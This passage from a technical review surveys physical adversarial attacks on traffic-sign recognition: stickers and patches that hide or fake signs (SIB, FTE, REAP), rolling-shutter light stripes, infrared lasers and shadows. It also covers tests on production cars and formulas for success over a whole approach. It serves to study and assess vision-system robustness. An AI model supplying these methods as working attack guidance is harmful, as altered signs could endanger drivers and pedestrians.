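| 400 pixels | 480,000 | 0.000000173 | 0.11/255 | 0.29 |

By MSE, the attack became ten times easier. By total change, it became about twice as hard.

This network resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels before processing it, so its input size stayed the same. Only the fineness of the attacker's changes varied. In a 64-pixel image, each pixel controls about 12 of the pixels that the network receives. The totals in the table assume that the published errors refer to the images before resizing. The undefended ResNet-50 has no resizing step, so neither issue applies to it. On Food-30, its MSE fell from 0.0000135 to 0.00000172 as resolution increased, while its total change rose from 0.41 to 0.91. The total rose for every combination of network design and defence on VegSeed and Food-30,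 but fell for seven of the 16 combinations on ResynthDB.

MSE is probably the fairer of the two measures for comparing sizes. Replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones doesn't change a pattern's MSE, but enlarging the pattern this way from 64 to 400 pixels would multiply the total by 6.25. The total for the CLIP-based network only doubled, so the attack became easier relative to the picture.

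At every size in the table, though, the typical change is less than half of 1/255, the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can store, so saving the image would probably remove much of it. These attacks are digital, and no printed pattern could reproduce them.

### When larger images help the defender

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found the opposite trend, at least over a narrow range of resolutions. They adversarially trained networks on 224 × 224 versions of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection in 1,000 classes, using a per-pixel limit of 4/255. They then tested the same networks on versions between 192 and 384 pixels wide. Every network was most robust at 256 or 288 pixels, even though a fixed per-pixel limit makes the attacker more powerful on larger images.

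The table shows the results for one of their largest networks, a ConvNeXt-B. The last two rows are arithmetic calculations that use Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' definition of success.

| Share of images | 192 pixels | 224 pixels | 256 pixels | 288 pixels | 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without an attack | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Correct under attack, limit 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
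| Correct under attack, limit 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |
| Correct answers that the 4/255 attack overturned | 28.5% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 26.4% | 26.7% |
| Correct answers that the 8/255 attack overturned | 60.2% | 59.9% | 59.7% | 61.6% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement above 224 pixels comes from better recognition rather than greater resistance to attack. Under the 4/255 limit, the attack overturned about a quarter of the correct answers at every size from 224 pixels up. Under the 8/255 limit, extra pixels helped the attacker more than the network once the images were wider than 256 pixels. Singh and colleagues also tried raising a limit on the total change to the image in proportion to its width, which keeps the allowed mean squared error constant, and found only marginal gains.

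Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested how extra pixels affect an attack when they add no information about the subject. The network he attacked takes 384 × 384 images and had to tell apart two sets of 32 × 32 photographs, one familiar to it and one not. In one version of the attack, he altered the small image and then enlarged it. In the other, he enlarged the image first and then altered it, which gave the attacker 144 times as many pixels to change. The score is 100% for perfect separation and 50% for guessing.

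With a per-pixel limit of 1/255, attacking the small images lowered the score from 98.0% to 93.1%, while attacking the enlarged ones lowered it to 41.3%. Under a second scoring method, the scores after the attacks were 90.1% for the small images and 71.8% for the enlarged ones. The comparison used only 32 attacked images, and the task wasn't ordinary classification, but the difference is large. The network evidently responds to fine patterns that a 32 × 32 image cannot contain.

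*On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Pan and Zufelt, 2020) had earlier found that more pixels can make a network either easier or harder to attack. The researchers rescaled five standard datasets and trained a new network at each size. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, networks trained on the smallest images (14 × 14) resisted per-pixel attacks best in all but one case. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the original 32 × 32 size did better than either 16 × 16 or 64 × 64. The researchers suggested that shrinking the photographs removed features the network needed, while enlarging them only gave the attacker more pixels to change. They drew no conclusion from undefended ImageNet networks because the attacks left these at most 3.1% accurate at any size.

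The pattern changed with defences that smooth the image. Larger images then generally did better against small perturbations, since smoothing destroys less of what matters in them. When larger perturbations were allowed, accuracy dropped more steeply on larger images. JPEG compression on ImageNet, for instance, worked very poorly for 224-pixel images at perturbation limits of 8/255 and 16/255.

| Study | What changed | Network | Limit on the attacker | Effect of more pixels |
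|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues | Images shrunk to 64–400 pixels | New one for each size | MSE | Easier to attack |
| Singh and colleagues | Test images of 192–384 pixels | Same one throughout | Per pixel | Slightly more accurate under attack up to 256 or 288 pixels, then less |
| Fort | Attack before or after enlarging | Same one throughout | Per pixel | Much easier to attack |
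| Pan and Zufelt | Images at three sizes per dataset | New one for each size | Per pixel | Mostly easier to attack without a defence |

These results are compatible. Extra pixels can add real detail, which helps the network recognise the subject, and they always give a per-pixel attacker more values to change. In Fort's test they added no detail, so only the attacker benefited. Singh and colleagues went from 224 to 288 pixels per side, which is about 65% more pixels, and the two effects nearly balanced. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues increased the number of pixels 39-fold and left out images that the network misread without an attack, which removes most of the benefit of better recognition.

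Training may also matter. An adversarially trained network probably depends less on faint, fine patterns, so extra pixels would give an attacker less to exploit. That can't be the whole explanation, because the adversarially trained networks of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also became easier to fool as images got larger.

### How many pixels a sign covers

For a sign that faces the camera near the middle of the view,

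pixels across the sign = focal length in pixels × width of the sign ÷ distance

The focal length in pixels is half the image width divided by the tangent of half the viewing angle. With a 60-degree view, it is about 1,109 for an image 1,280 pixels wide and 3,326 for one 3,840 pixels wide. A sign 0.75 m wide then has the following widths in the image:

| Distance | 1,280-pixel image | 3,840-pixel image |
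|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 83 pixels | 249 pixels |
| 26 m | 32 pixels | 96 pixels |
| 50 m | 17 pixels | 50 pixels |
| 78 m | 11 pixels | 32 pixels |
| 200 m | 4 pixels | 12 pixels |

The last figure is close to the 10 × 10 pixels that Lazar and colleagues give for distant signs. A sign measures 32 pixels at about 78 m in the sharper camera and at about 26 m in the other. At 100 km/h, the sharper camera captures the sign at that size just under two seconds earlier.

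A better camera therefore still produces small sign images, but from signs farther away. If a system starts to track a sign when it is 10 pixels wide, the sign is narrower than 32 pixels for 69% of the remaining distance, whichever camera the car has. The images in GTSRB are 15 to 222 pixels wide, which corresponds to distances of about 55 m to 4 m for the smaller camera image and 166 m to 11 m for the larger one.

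If the 3,840-pixel camera has a 120-degree view, like the Zenseact camera, and an ordinary lens that keeps straight lines straight, its focal length is also 1,109 pixels, so a sign is the same number of pixels wide as in the 1,280-pixel image. Shrinking the frame to save computing time similarly reduces the number of pixels across a sign.

At any given distance, a camera that puts more pixels on a sign captures finer detail in a printed pattern. When a 0.75 m sign is 32 pixels wide, each pixel averages the colour over a square about 2.3 cm wide, and anything finer blurs away. At 96 pixels, the square is about 0.8 cm wide. The extra pixels could help an attacker who relies on fine detail, but they also give the classifier a clearer view of the real sign.

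### Why the usual limits do not fit a sticker

Suppose that someone puts a 10 × 10 cm sticker on a 0.75 m sign and that it changes each colour value underneath by 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1. The sticker covers 1.8% of the square around the sign. It has one physical size, but the usual measures treat it in very different ways:

| Measure | Sign 32 pixels wide | Sign 96 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
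| Largest change per pixel (L∞) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total change (L2) | 3.7 | 11.1 |
| MSE over the sign | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| Pixels changed | 18 | 164 |

The per-pixel measure puts no limit on area, because it would be the same for a tiny dot and for a poster over the whole sign. The total change triples when the car covers two-thirds of the distance to the sign, even though the sticker hasn't changed. MSE stays constant as the car approaches, but a faint tint of 17/255 over the whole sign, which is a very different attack, would have the same MSE as the sticker.

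Limiting the number of changed pixels comes closer to describing a sticker. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* analyses attacks under such a limit. But the limit lets an attacker scatter changes anywhere in the image, whereas a sticker is a single patch, and the number of pixels a sticker covers still rises as the car approaches. Expressing the limit as a share of the sign's area avoids the second problem.

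The sticker's MSE is also about 2,500 times the error that fooled the undefended CLIP-based network at 64 pixels. Results about the faintest change that fools a network are therefore poor evidence of what an attacker can do by printing anything inside a small area. Tests of patches in whole scenes are more relevant.

A search of preprints posted since June 2024 found no controlled test of resolution on traffic signs, though an older one may exist. The nearest evidence comes from *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which describes an attack using patches along the edges of signs. The researchers printed attacked signs on A4 paper and photographed them from several angles and distances, starting at 0.5 m. The attack worked less well in these photographs, and the researchers thought this was partly because image quality fell with distance. All four classifiers correctly identified unaltered prints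 in the same positions, so the signs were still readable.

That result fits the idea that a pattern loses its effect as it covers fewer pixels, but distance also affects focus and lighting. A4 paper is 21 cm wide, so photographing it from 0.5 m is like photographing a 0.75 m sign from less than 2 m. A controlled test would start with high-resolution photographs of real signs, shrink them in steps and train a network at each size. It would keep the sticker's share of the sign fixed and use a new pattern designed for each size, since a pattern made for one resolution may fail at another merely because the resolutions don't match.

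## From cropped sign images to detectors and real cameras

Unlike a GTSRB classifier, a sign detector can report no sign at all, so an attacker can succeed by making it miss the sign. Some attacks on real cameras also exploit the way the sensor records light, and tests on existing image files cannot reveal them.

### How a detector finds a sign

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, attacked YOLO v5, a one-step detector that takes 640 × 640 images. YOLO v5 lays three grids over the image, with 20 × 20, 40 × 40 and 80 × 80 cells, to find objects of different sizes. Every cell proposes three boxes, which gives

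3 × (20² + 40² + 80²) = 25,200 candidate boxes

The network gives each box a position, a probability that it contains an object and a probability for each class. The box's confidence score is the object probability times the highest class probability. The detector discards every box that scores below a threshold τ, then removes duplicates that overlap a higher-scoring box.

A hiding attack therefore has to push the score of every box on the sign below τ, while an appearing attack has to raise only one box's score above it. Having more boxes makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to create a false one. According to *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), researchers widely believed that detectors were much harder to fool than classifiers partly because of these thousands of boxes.

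Attacking a detector is easier than one would expect from the number of boxes, though. All the boxes come from the same network, so a pattern that disturbs its early layers can lower many scores at once. Most boxes also cover other parts of the image. For their hiding attack, Jia and colleagues worked on only the ten most confident boxes per image among those that overlapped the sign well.

Raising the threshold τ makes a real sign easier to hide and a false one harder to create. A classifier has no such setting, so an attacker has to make a wrong label score highest, whereas hiding a sign from a detector only requires pushing the right label's score just below τ. Published hiding rates therefore depend partly on the choice of τ. Jia and colleagues used 0.25 for hiding attacks, and other studies have used 0.5 or more.

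Large images also make detectors harder to train and run. Jia and colleagues trained their detectors on TT100K, whose images measure 2048 × 2048 pixels. Training failed when they shrank the images to 640 × 640, which reduces a 32-pixel sign to 10 pixels, so they cut each image into 16 tiles of 640 × 640 instead. An 8-megapixel frame like Zenseact's would need at least 28 such tiles, which would produce about 700,000 candidate boxes and take 28 times the computation of a single shrunken frame.

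Shrinking an image before it reaches the network removes fine detail from the sign and from anything stuck on it. Lazar and colleagues report that even without this shrinking, a network's own downsampling often erases the visual features of a sign 200 m away. Losing detail probably helps an attacker who wants to hide a sign, since the detector already gives a faint sign a low score. But it should hinder an attacker who wants the sign misread in a particular way, because that takes detail.

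Movement mostly favours the defender because one printed pattern has to work as the sign's size in the image changes. A sign appears three times as wide at 10 m as at 30 m, and different cells in the detector's grid detect it as it grows.

Context also helps the defender, at least against attacks that hide a sign from the detector. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) put stickers on a stop sign and filmed it with and without its pole, indoors and outdoors. The table gives the share of frames in which the stickers fooled the detector.

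| Position of the stop sign | YOLO v3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors, no pole | 100% | 91.1% |
| Indoors, on a pole | 92.4% | 75.1% |
| Outdoors, no pole | 76.6% | 81% |
| Outdoors, on a pole | 53% | 67% |

Light differs between a laboratory and a street, so the researchers also digitally pasted the sign into 10,000 indoor and outdoor scenes. With the pole attached, an outdoor background lowered the attack's success rate from 89% to 73% for YOLO v3 and from 93% to 74% for Faster R-CNN. The detectors had evidently learned where stop signs usually stand. Cropped benchmark images leave out nearly all of a sign's surroundings, so they are easier to attack than signs on a street.

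### Two attacks designed for the road

Zhao and colleagues' attack, which later papers call SIB, followed the 2017–2018 debate over whether printed patterns could fool detectors at all. The researchers had full access to YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN, both trained on MS-COCO. Their hiding attack used stickers covering 20–25% of a real stop sign to make the detectors miss it, and their appearing attack used a 60 × 60 cm poster to make them detect an object that wasn't there. They filmed both with phones.

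The stickers hid the sign more often when the researchers designed them by simulating the sign in plausible street scenes rather than random ones. The average hiding rate, viewed head-on from 5 m to 25 m away, rose from 31% to 53% for YOLO v3 and from 43% to 67% for Faster R-CNN. Disturbing the network's intermediate layers as well as its final output raised the YOLO v3 rate to 60%.

Distance affected the two kinds of attack in opposite ways. Hiding the real sign worked in 89% of frames at 20–25 m, averaged over four viewing angles, but in 70% at 10–15 m, where the detector had a clearer view. The false stop sign worked in over 98% of frames at 5–10 m on a cloudy day, and on a sunny day its success rate fell quickly beyond 15 m. If the detector finds the real sign only at close range, the car may not have room to stop. Zhao and colleagues cite a braking distance of 20 m for a car at 60 km/h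 on a dry road.

They then filmed from a car that started 25 m away and drove at about 6 or 30 km/h. Hiding attacks succeeded in 60–75% of frames and appearing attacks in 63–81%. Success rates were not consistently lower at the higher speed.

How well the attacks transferred depended heavily on the model they were designed on. Stickers designed on Faster R-CNN to hide a sign fooled other detectors in 58–78% of outdoor frames, but those designed on YOLO v3 mostly did so in less than 20%. Mask R-CNN, a two-step detector, missed the real sign in only 9% of outdoor frames under the YOLO v3 hiding attack, yet reported the false one in 56.2%. The researchers suggested that Mask R-CNN is very sensitive to stop signs, which makes them hard to hide from it and easy to fake.

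Jia and colleagues' attack, later called FTE, targeted a 40 km/h speed limit sign. They made the altered signs to the specifications for real ones and filmed more than 100,000 frames at distances of up to 30 m, in sun, under cloud and at night. They designed every pattern on YOLO v5 and tested that detector from a car moving at 20–30 km/h. They also ran four other detectors on head-on footage to measure how well the attack transferred.

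| Aim of the attack | YOLO v5, moving car | Faster R-CNN | SSD | RetinaNet | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the sign | 96.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 71.0% | 97.6% |
| Create a false sign | 60.5% | 54.7% | 28.2% | 11.9% | 19.7% |
| Cause any wrong reading | 90.5% | 99.8% | 100% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| Turn 40 into 60 | 92.9% | 58.6% | 46.4% | 2.0% | 0% |

The transfer rates for hiding are high, but all five detectors were trained on the same TT100K images. A carmaker's detector would probably differ more. RetinaNet and CenterNet were also poor at finding small objects, so they might have missed some of the signs counted as hidden even without an attack. This problem affects the bottom row less, and that row shows that a transfer attack may fail completely when the attacker needs one particular wrong answer.

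Averages over a whole drive can also hide large differences between conditions. With the sign 1.5 m above the ground on a sunny day, the attack that turned 40 into 60 worked in about 3% of frames at 25–30 m. Raising the sign to 5.5 m increased this to 57%. At night, the same attack hardly worked within 10 m.

Jia and colleagues also drove a new 2021 car past two of their signs. The car normally displayed the speed limit after passing a sign, but it did not show 40 after either the pattern designed to hide the sign or the one designed to cause any wrong reading. Wang and colleagues later reproduced both the SIB and FTE attacks on the original detectors, with success rates of 84.5% and 98.7% respectively, before trying them on several production cars.

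### REAP: patches on thousands of real signs

Filming takes so long that physical studies use only a few signs. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built the Realistic Adversarial Patch benchmark (*REAP*) to combine the scale of digital tests with street conditions. It contains 14,651 real signs in 8,433 photographs from Mapillary Vistas, a worldwide collection of street scenes.

The patches are digital. For each sign, the researchers marked reference points on its outline and used them to tilt and scale the patch to match the sign. They adjusted the patch's colours to the light in the photograph by replacing each value P with αP + β, where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. To check the method, they photographed 11 signs in four scenes, each with and without a printed patch, and chose the adjustments that came closest to the real prints.

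Patch sizes are set in inches, so they don't depend on image resolution. The small patch is 10 × 10 inches (about 25 × 25 cm), the medium one is 10 × 20, and the large one is two 10 × 20 patches. On a stop sign 36 inches wide, these would cover about 9%, 19% and 37% of the surface. The attacker has full access to the detector but must use one design for all signs of the same type, as someone handing out stickers would.

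Hingun and colleagues compared these signs with the kind of synthetic test that earlier studies had used, in which one clean drawing of a sign is rotated slightly and pasted into random backgrounds. For this comparison they sorted the real signs into 11 groups by shape and size. The table shows the share of signs that the detector missed or misnamed with a patch, out of those it recognised without one.

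| Detector | Test | Small patch | Medium patch | Large patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Synthetic signs | 73.1% | 88.3% | 99.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | Real signs | 39.2% | 56.1% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | Synthetic signs | 88.6% | 91.1% | 100% |
| YOLOF | Real signs | 38.9% | 52.8% | 86.1% |
| DINO | Synthetic signs | 56.9% | 72.6% | 96.4% |
| DINO | Real signs | 28.0% | 38.4% | 83.5% |

The synthetic test overstated the attack's success in every case. Lighting explains a good part of the difference, because a digital patch at full contrast is more vivid than the same patch would be on a dull street. When the researchers stopped matching the patch to the light in the photograph, its success rose by 14 percentage points against Faster R-CNN and 23 against YOLOF.

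Hingun and colleagues conclude that patch attacks on road signs are less effective than previously believed. Their results support this for the small patch but hardly for the large ones, which still defeat all three detectors on more than four-fifths of real signs. They note that earlier physical studies, including SIB, used patches of roughly the large size, so those studies' high success rates are to be expected. They also argue that people would notice such patches, which is plausible, but the benchmark did not test whether anyone would notice or remove them.

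The results also depend on the set-up. In the main version of REAP, which has 100 sign classes, the small patch raised the share of signs that Faster R-CNN missed or misclassified from 4.3% to 15.4%. In the version with 11 groups, the share rose from 20.2% to 50.5%. The attacker had 50 sample images per group in that version but only five per class in the main one, which may partly explain why the attack was weaker in the main results. The two versions also group signs differently, so the effect of having more images is hard to isolate.

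Adversarial training greatly reduced the small patch's success rate on real signs, to 5.1% for Faster R-CNN, 12.7% for YOLOF and 0.1% for DINO. Against the large patches, Faster R-CNN still failed on 53.6% of signs and YOLOF on 64.3%. DINO failed on only 4.3%, but in the main version of the benchmark it recognised signs better with patches than without them. Hingun and colleagues suspected that it had overfitted to some of the training patches, and called for more research before anyone relied on its apparent robustness.

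REAP tests single frames, so it cannot show whether a patch would keep working as a car approaches the sign. It also does not show how well patches work at the highest camera resolutions. Measurements of attacks on detectors that run on 8-megapixel frames are hard to find, even in papers from 2025 and 2026.

### Rolling shutters and infrared light

Many vehicle cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of an image one after another. A lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice can therefore brighten some rows and leave others dark. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes GhostStripe, a system that uses this effect to put coloured stripes on a sign in the camera image while the sign looks normal to people.

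In each colour channel, the recorded value at column u and row v is

I(u, v) = A(u, v) + B(u, v) × g(v)

Here A is the scene in ambient light, B is the extra light from the lamp at full power, and g(v) is the lamp's average relative brightness while row v is exposed. Stripes appear when g changes from row to row. With a long exposure, neighbouring rows collect light over nearly the same period, so g barely changes and the stripes fade.

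Guo and colleagues tested GhostStripe by driving past a stop sign at about 10 km/h with a camera from the reference hardware of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving platform. The basic version, which can't control what the sign is misread as, caused errors in an average of 81.5% of frames when the attackers knew the classifier's internals and 73.4% when they could only query it. A version that made the classifier read the stop sign as "priority road" succeeded in an average of 83.2% and 82.4% of frames, respectively, but it required a sensor attached to the victim's car.

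The lamp hardly affected the detector, whose boxes overlapped the true position of the sign by about 94%. The attack worked entirely on the classifier, which named every sign correctly when it received the same boxes cropped from images without the stripes.

Camera settings mattered more than the network in one of the laboratory tests. With exposures of 1/750 s or shorter, the targeted attack worked well at every distance tested. At 1/500 s it worked only when the sign was closer than the equivalent of 17.5 m, and at 1/250 s it never produced the intended label. Strong ambient light also weakened the attack. A camera that exposes all its rows at once would remove the effect, whatever classifier the car uses.

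Infrared attacks depend on whether a camera filters out infrared light. Image sensors respond to some infrared light that people can't see, and ordinary cameras have a filter to block it. Some vehicle cameras don't, and driver-assistance systems already use infrared-sensitive cameras to improve night vision. In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) showed that an infrared laser reflected off a sign can leave a mark that only such cameras record. They tested the attack on two common designs of sign-recognition system and four infrared-sensitive cameras, without using the models' internals, and report success rates of up to 100% indoors with everything still and at least 80.5% outdoors from a moving vehicle.

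Newer work has looked for more practical light sources. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes a rapidly rotating infrared display that shows the camera a structured pattern, which an attacker can change or switch on when needed. According to the paper, earlier infrared attacks were limited by their reliance on fixed patterns, continuous light and often high-power lasers.

Infrared patterns can also be detected. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) found that its attack patterns add many more edges and shapes than a normal sign contains, so counting shapes separates most attacked images from clean ones. The check worked slightly less well on footage from a moving vehicle, probably because signs up to 30 m away were too small to divide into shapes reliably.

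GTSRB and LISA can't measure how vulnerable a camera is to attacks like these. An experimenter can add simulated stripes or bright spots to a crop, but whether a camera would record them depends on its shutter, exposure and filter. A network could score perfectly on these benchmarks and still fail with one camera while working normally with another.

### Compression and shadows

After exposure, a camera's processor adjusts brightness and colour, and some systems compress the result. Zhao and colleagues doubted that compression or filtering would stop SIB's adversarial patterns, because they had designed the patterns to survive random noise and many changes of view. Their phones applied the usual consumer-camera processing, but a car's camera may treat colour and contrast differently, and neither SIB nor FTE isolates the effect of this processing.

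The clearest evidence on compression comes from small crops and involves the shadow attack, developed on GTSRB and LISA images. The attack darkens a polygon on the sign and searches for a shape and position that cause an error, without access to the model's internals.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues used one fixed classifier to make shadowed GTSRB images, then tested four other networks on them. Accuracy fell from 96–99% on clean images to 57–71% on shadowed ones. Compressing the shadowed images as JPEGs lowered accuracy by a further 11.8 percentage points for ResNet-18, 8.2 for ResNet-34, 8.0 for Swin-T and 0.8 for ViT-B/16. A shadow is a broad change with few fine details, so JPEG compression leaves it largely intact while removing details of the sign that might have helped the network.

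For the same reason, a shadow should survive downsampling and distance better than a finely printed sticker, but a test on crops can't show whether a detector would find the shaded sign. Trees and buildings often shade signs, so a detector's training data from street scenes includes many partly shaded examples. The attacker also has to keep the shadow in place as the sun moves. A high success rate on crops is therefore a reason to test shadows on detectors, though it is a poor estimate of the success rate there.

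### What survives the step from crop to scene

The vulnerability seen with cropped sign images carries over to detectors and real cameras. SIB and FTE fooled detectors as a camera approached real signs, and REAP's large patches fooled them on thousands of different signs. However, these attackers had full access to the models and could use conspicuous patterns.

Whether a particular attack still works on a car depends on whether the car's software detects and classifies signs in one system or two. RP2's printed signs failed against detectors in 2017 because those detectors did both in one system. Where a detector passes its crop to a separate classifier, that classifier does the same task as in the benchmark. GhostStripe shows that an attacker can then succeed by fooling only the classifier. A sticker designed on cropped images could work in the same way if the detector still finds the sign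 and the sticker still fools the classifier when the crop is slightly misaligned.

Attack success rates measured on cropped sign images do not carry over to detectors and real cameras. In REAP, the small patch's success rate fell by 29 to 50 percentage points when real signs replaced synthetic ones, even though the detector and patch size stayed the same. Tests on 32 × 32 crops resemble street conditions even less than REAP's synthetic signs do.

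Robustness rankings look fragile, though the evidence is indirect. DINO resisted the large patches best on synthetic signs and Faster R-CNN did best on real ones, both by small margins. The sign types that were easiest to attack in one test were not reliably the easiest in the other. Both tests used whole scenes, so they do not show whether rankings change between crops and full frames. Testing that would require applying the same defences to a classifier on GTSRB and a detector on full frames, then attacking each defended model with patterns designed for it.

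## From single frames to traffic-sign systems in production cars

A camera that takes 20 frames a second records a sign about 45 times as a car covers the last 30 m at 48 km/h (30 mph). The driver sees only one result, such as a speed limit on the dashboard, so an attack on a production car succeeds or fails over the whole approach. The main tests on production cars have produced success rates of about 40%, 7% and 97%, but these are hard to compare because each test used a different kind of attack and a different definition of success.

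### Signs designed on GTSRB, tested on a car

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) at the car-electronics company Harman ran the most direct test of whether benchmark attacks work on a car. They trained two classifiers on the speed-limit signs in GTSRB, about 17,000 images in eight classes. One classified 32 × 32 images with 98% accuracy, and the other classified 128 × 128 images with 98.5% accuracy. They searched for alterations that would make the classifiers misclassify one speed limit as another even when angle, size and brightness varied randomly, then enlarged each alteration to fit a full-sized sign. They used only shades of grey so that the result would look like wear or sun damage.

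The researchers expected fewer than 5% of these signs to fool a car whose software they could not inspect, so they filtered them before printing. They showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed it from 7 to 15 m away and ran the photographs through a classifier they had not used to design the signs. About 100 candidates fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it read the original sign correctly. The researchers then picked a smaller set by eye to print.

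On a test track in Israel, a production car drove past the printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h while the sign system's output was read from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the signs fooled the system, and those that worked did so on almost every lap. A sign counted as successful if the car reported the intended wrong speed limit or the sign system froze for about a minute. It counted as a failure if the car showed no reaction, although that is the goal of a hiding attack.

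The 40% refers to signs that had passed two rounds of selection, so it doesn't estimate how often a GTSRB attack works on a car. But the test does show that some patterns designed on GTSRB classifiers could fool the production system in at least one car of that period at normal road speeds.

The two input sizes also allowed a small test of the effect of resolution. Almost every attack designed on the 32-pixel classifier failed on the 128-pixel one, while attacks designed on the 128-pixel classifier transferred well to the 32-pixel one. Morgulis and colleagues found no strong evidence that the higher-resolution attacks also worked better on the car.

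### Three hiding attacks on four newer cars

Wang and colleagues tested more cars and focused on hiding attacks. They surveyed six earlier attacks that used printed stickers or posters and found that researchers had tried only two on a production car, each on a single car model and with one attempt per test.

The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they name five models, including one decoy (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), and call the tested cars C1 to C4. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both, for a total of five car-sign pairs.

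For each of the five pairs, Wang and colleagues tried RP2, SIB and FTE, the sticker attacks that had already transferred between research detectors. They designed each attack once on YOLO v5 and once on Faster R-CNN, which gave 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations, and tested each one in three drives. None of the original teams had released code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and from conversations with those teams. Their version of RP2 hid the sign in 60.5% of frames on its original detector, close to the published 63.5%.

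The two detectors were trained on MS-COCO for stop signs and on ARTS, a collection of American road signs, for speed limits. The test did not use GTSRB. It therefore covers attacks designed on detectors, which should be more likely to work against a car than attacks designed on cropped signs.

The researchers put the signs on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons and drove towards them from about 50 m away at 8 km/h (5 mph), the speed limit there. They judged each run by the car's display. A stop-sign attack counted as failed if the display showed a stop sign before the car passed the real one. A speed-limit attack counted as failed if the display showed the limit as the car passed the sign, because all three cars that read limits showed them only when halfway past the sign. These temporary signs were not on any map, so the cars could not have recognised them from stored map data.

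All the cars recognised the unaltered signs in every run. Two of the 30 attack combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed every time. The two successful attacks, RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and SIB designed on YOLO v5, both hid the stop sign from C2. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

That drop is partly because the original papers mostly measured success per frame on research detectors, while Wang and colleagues measured it per approach by a car. The attacks also ranked differently. FTE had the highest published transfer rate, at 89.8%, and had worked on a car in its own paper, yet it failed in all ten of its combinations. RP2, at 18.9%, produced one of the two successes. But two successes are too few to tell us much about which attack is best against cars in general.

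Three runs are also a small sample, since an attack that worked on half of all approaches would fail in all three one time in eight. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably not have changed the outcome, because each approach already gives the car many chances to detect the sign. They add that three runs with every sign took more than two hours per car, and that the light would have changed during a longer test.

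They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign systems sold in the United States in 2023. "At least" is too strong, because that share includes every car sold by all five named brands, even the one they did not test, and assumes that one model represents its whole brand.

### How long the cars remember a sign

To find out why the success rate was low, Wang and colleagues tested whether the cars kept a sign in memory after it disappeared. They parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds, and hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past the place where the sign had stood. If a speed limit appeared on the car's display at that point, or a stop sign disappeared from it only then, the car had stored both the sign and its position.

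C2, C3 and C4 did this in every run, even after 60 seconds, but C1 never did. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a lost object for three seconds at most, so the three cars must be using the spatial memorisation mentioned earlier. This design makes sense for a speed limit, which applies only from the sign onwards.

| Car | Stop-sign attacks that worked | Speed-limit attacks that worked | Sign still in memory after 60 s |
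|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 of 6 | Car does not read these signs | No |
| C2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | Car does not read these signs | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Car does not read these signs | 0 of 6 | Yes |

### From frames to whole approaches

Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to create a false one. A hiding attack fails if the car stores the real sign at any point on the approach, whereas a false sign has to be stored only once for the attack to work.

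Let d be the distance over which the car can detect an unaltered sign, v the car's speed and t the shortest time in which the car can memorise a sign. The car travels v × t metres in that time, so the approach consists of

m = d / (v × t)

memory segments. Suppose that an attack hides the sign in segment j with probability hⱼ, and that the segments are independent. The probability of hiding it for the whole approach is then

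SysHA = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

If a false sign is detected in segment j with probability aⱼ, the probability that the car misses it in every segment is the product of all the values 1 − aⱼ. The probability that the car memorises it at least once is therefore

SysAA = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₘ)

Wang and colleagues introduced both metrics. Experimenters usually measure success over fixed distance ranges, such as 5 to 10 m, which rarely match the memory segments, so the researchers raise the measured rate for each of n ranges to the power m/n. For a false sign, they do the same with one minus the rate.

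If a car travelling at 13.4 m/s (30 mph) can detect a sign from 30 m away and needs half a second to memorise it, the approach contains about 4.5 segments of 6.7 m each. Suppose an attack has an 80% chance of success in each segment. A hiding attack must succeed in all of them, so it works on 0.8^4.5, or about 37%, of approaches. An appearing attack needs to succeed in only one, so it works on 1 − 0.2^4.5, or 99.9%.

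The answer depends heavily on t. The memory test shows that one second is enough for three of the cars, but they may need much less. The following figures use the same distance, speed and 80% rate. A time of 0.05 seconds is a single frame at 20 frames a second.

| Time needed to memorise a sign | Memory segments | Hiding succeeds | Appearing succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2.2 | 61% | 97.3% |
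| 0.5 s | 4.5 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 0.2 s | 11.2 | 8% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.05 s | 44.8 | 0.005% | Over 99.9% |

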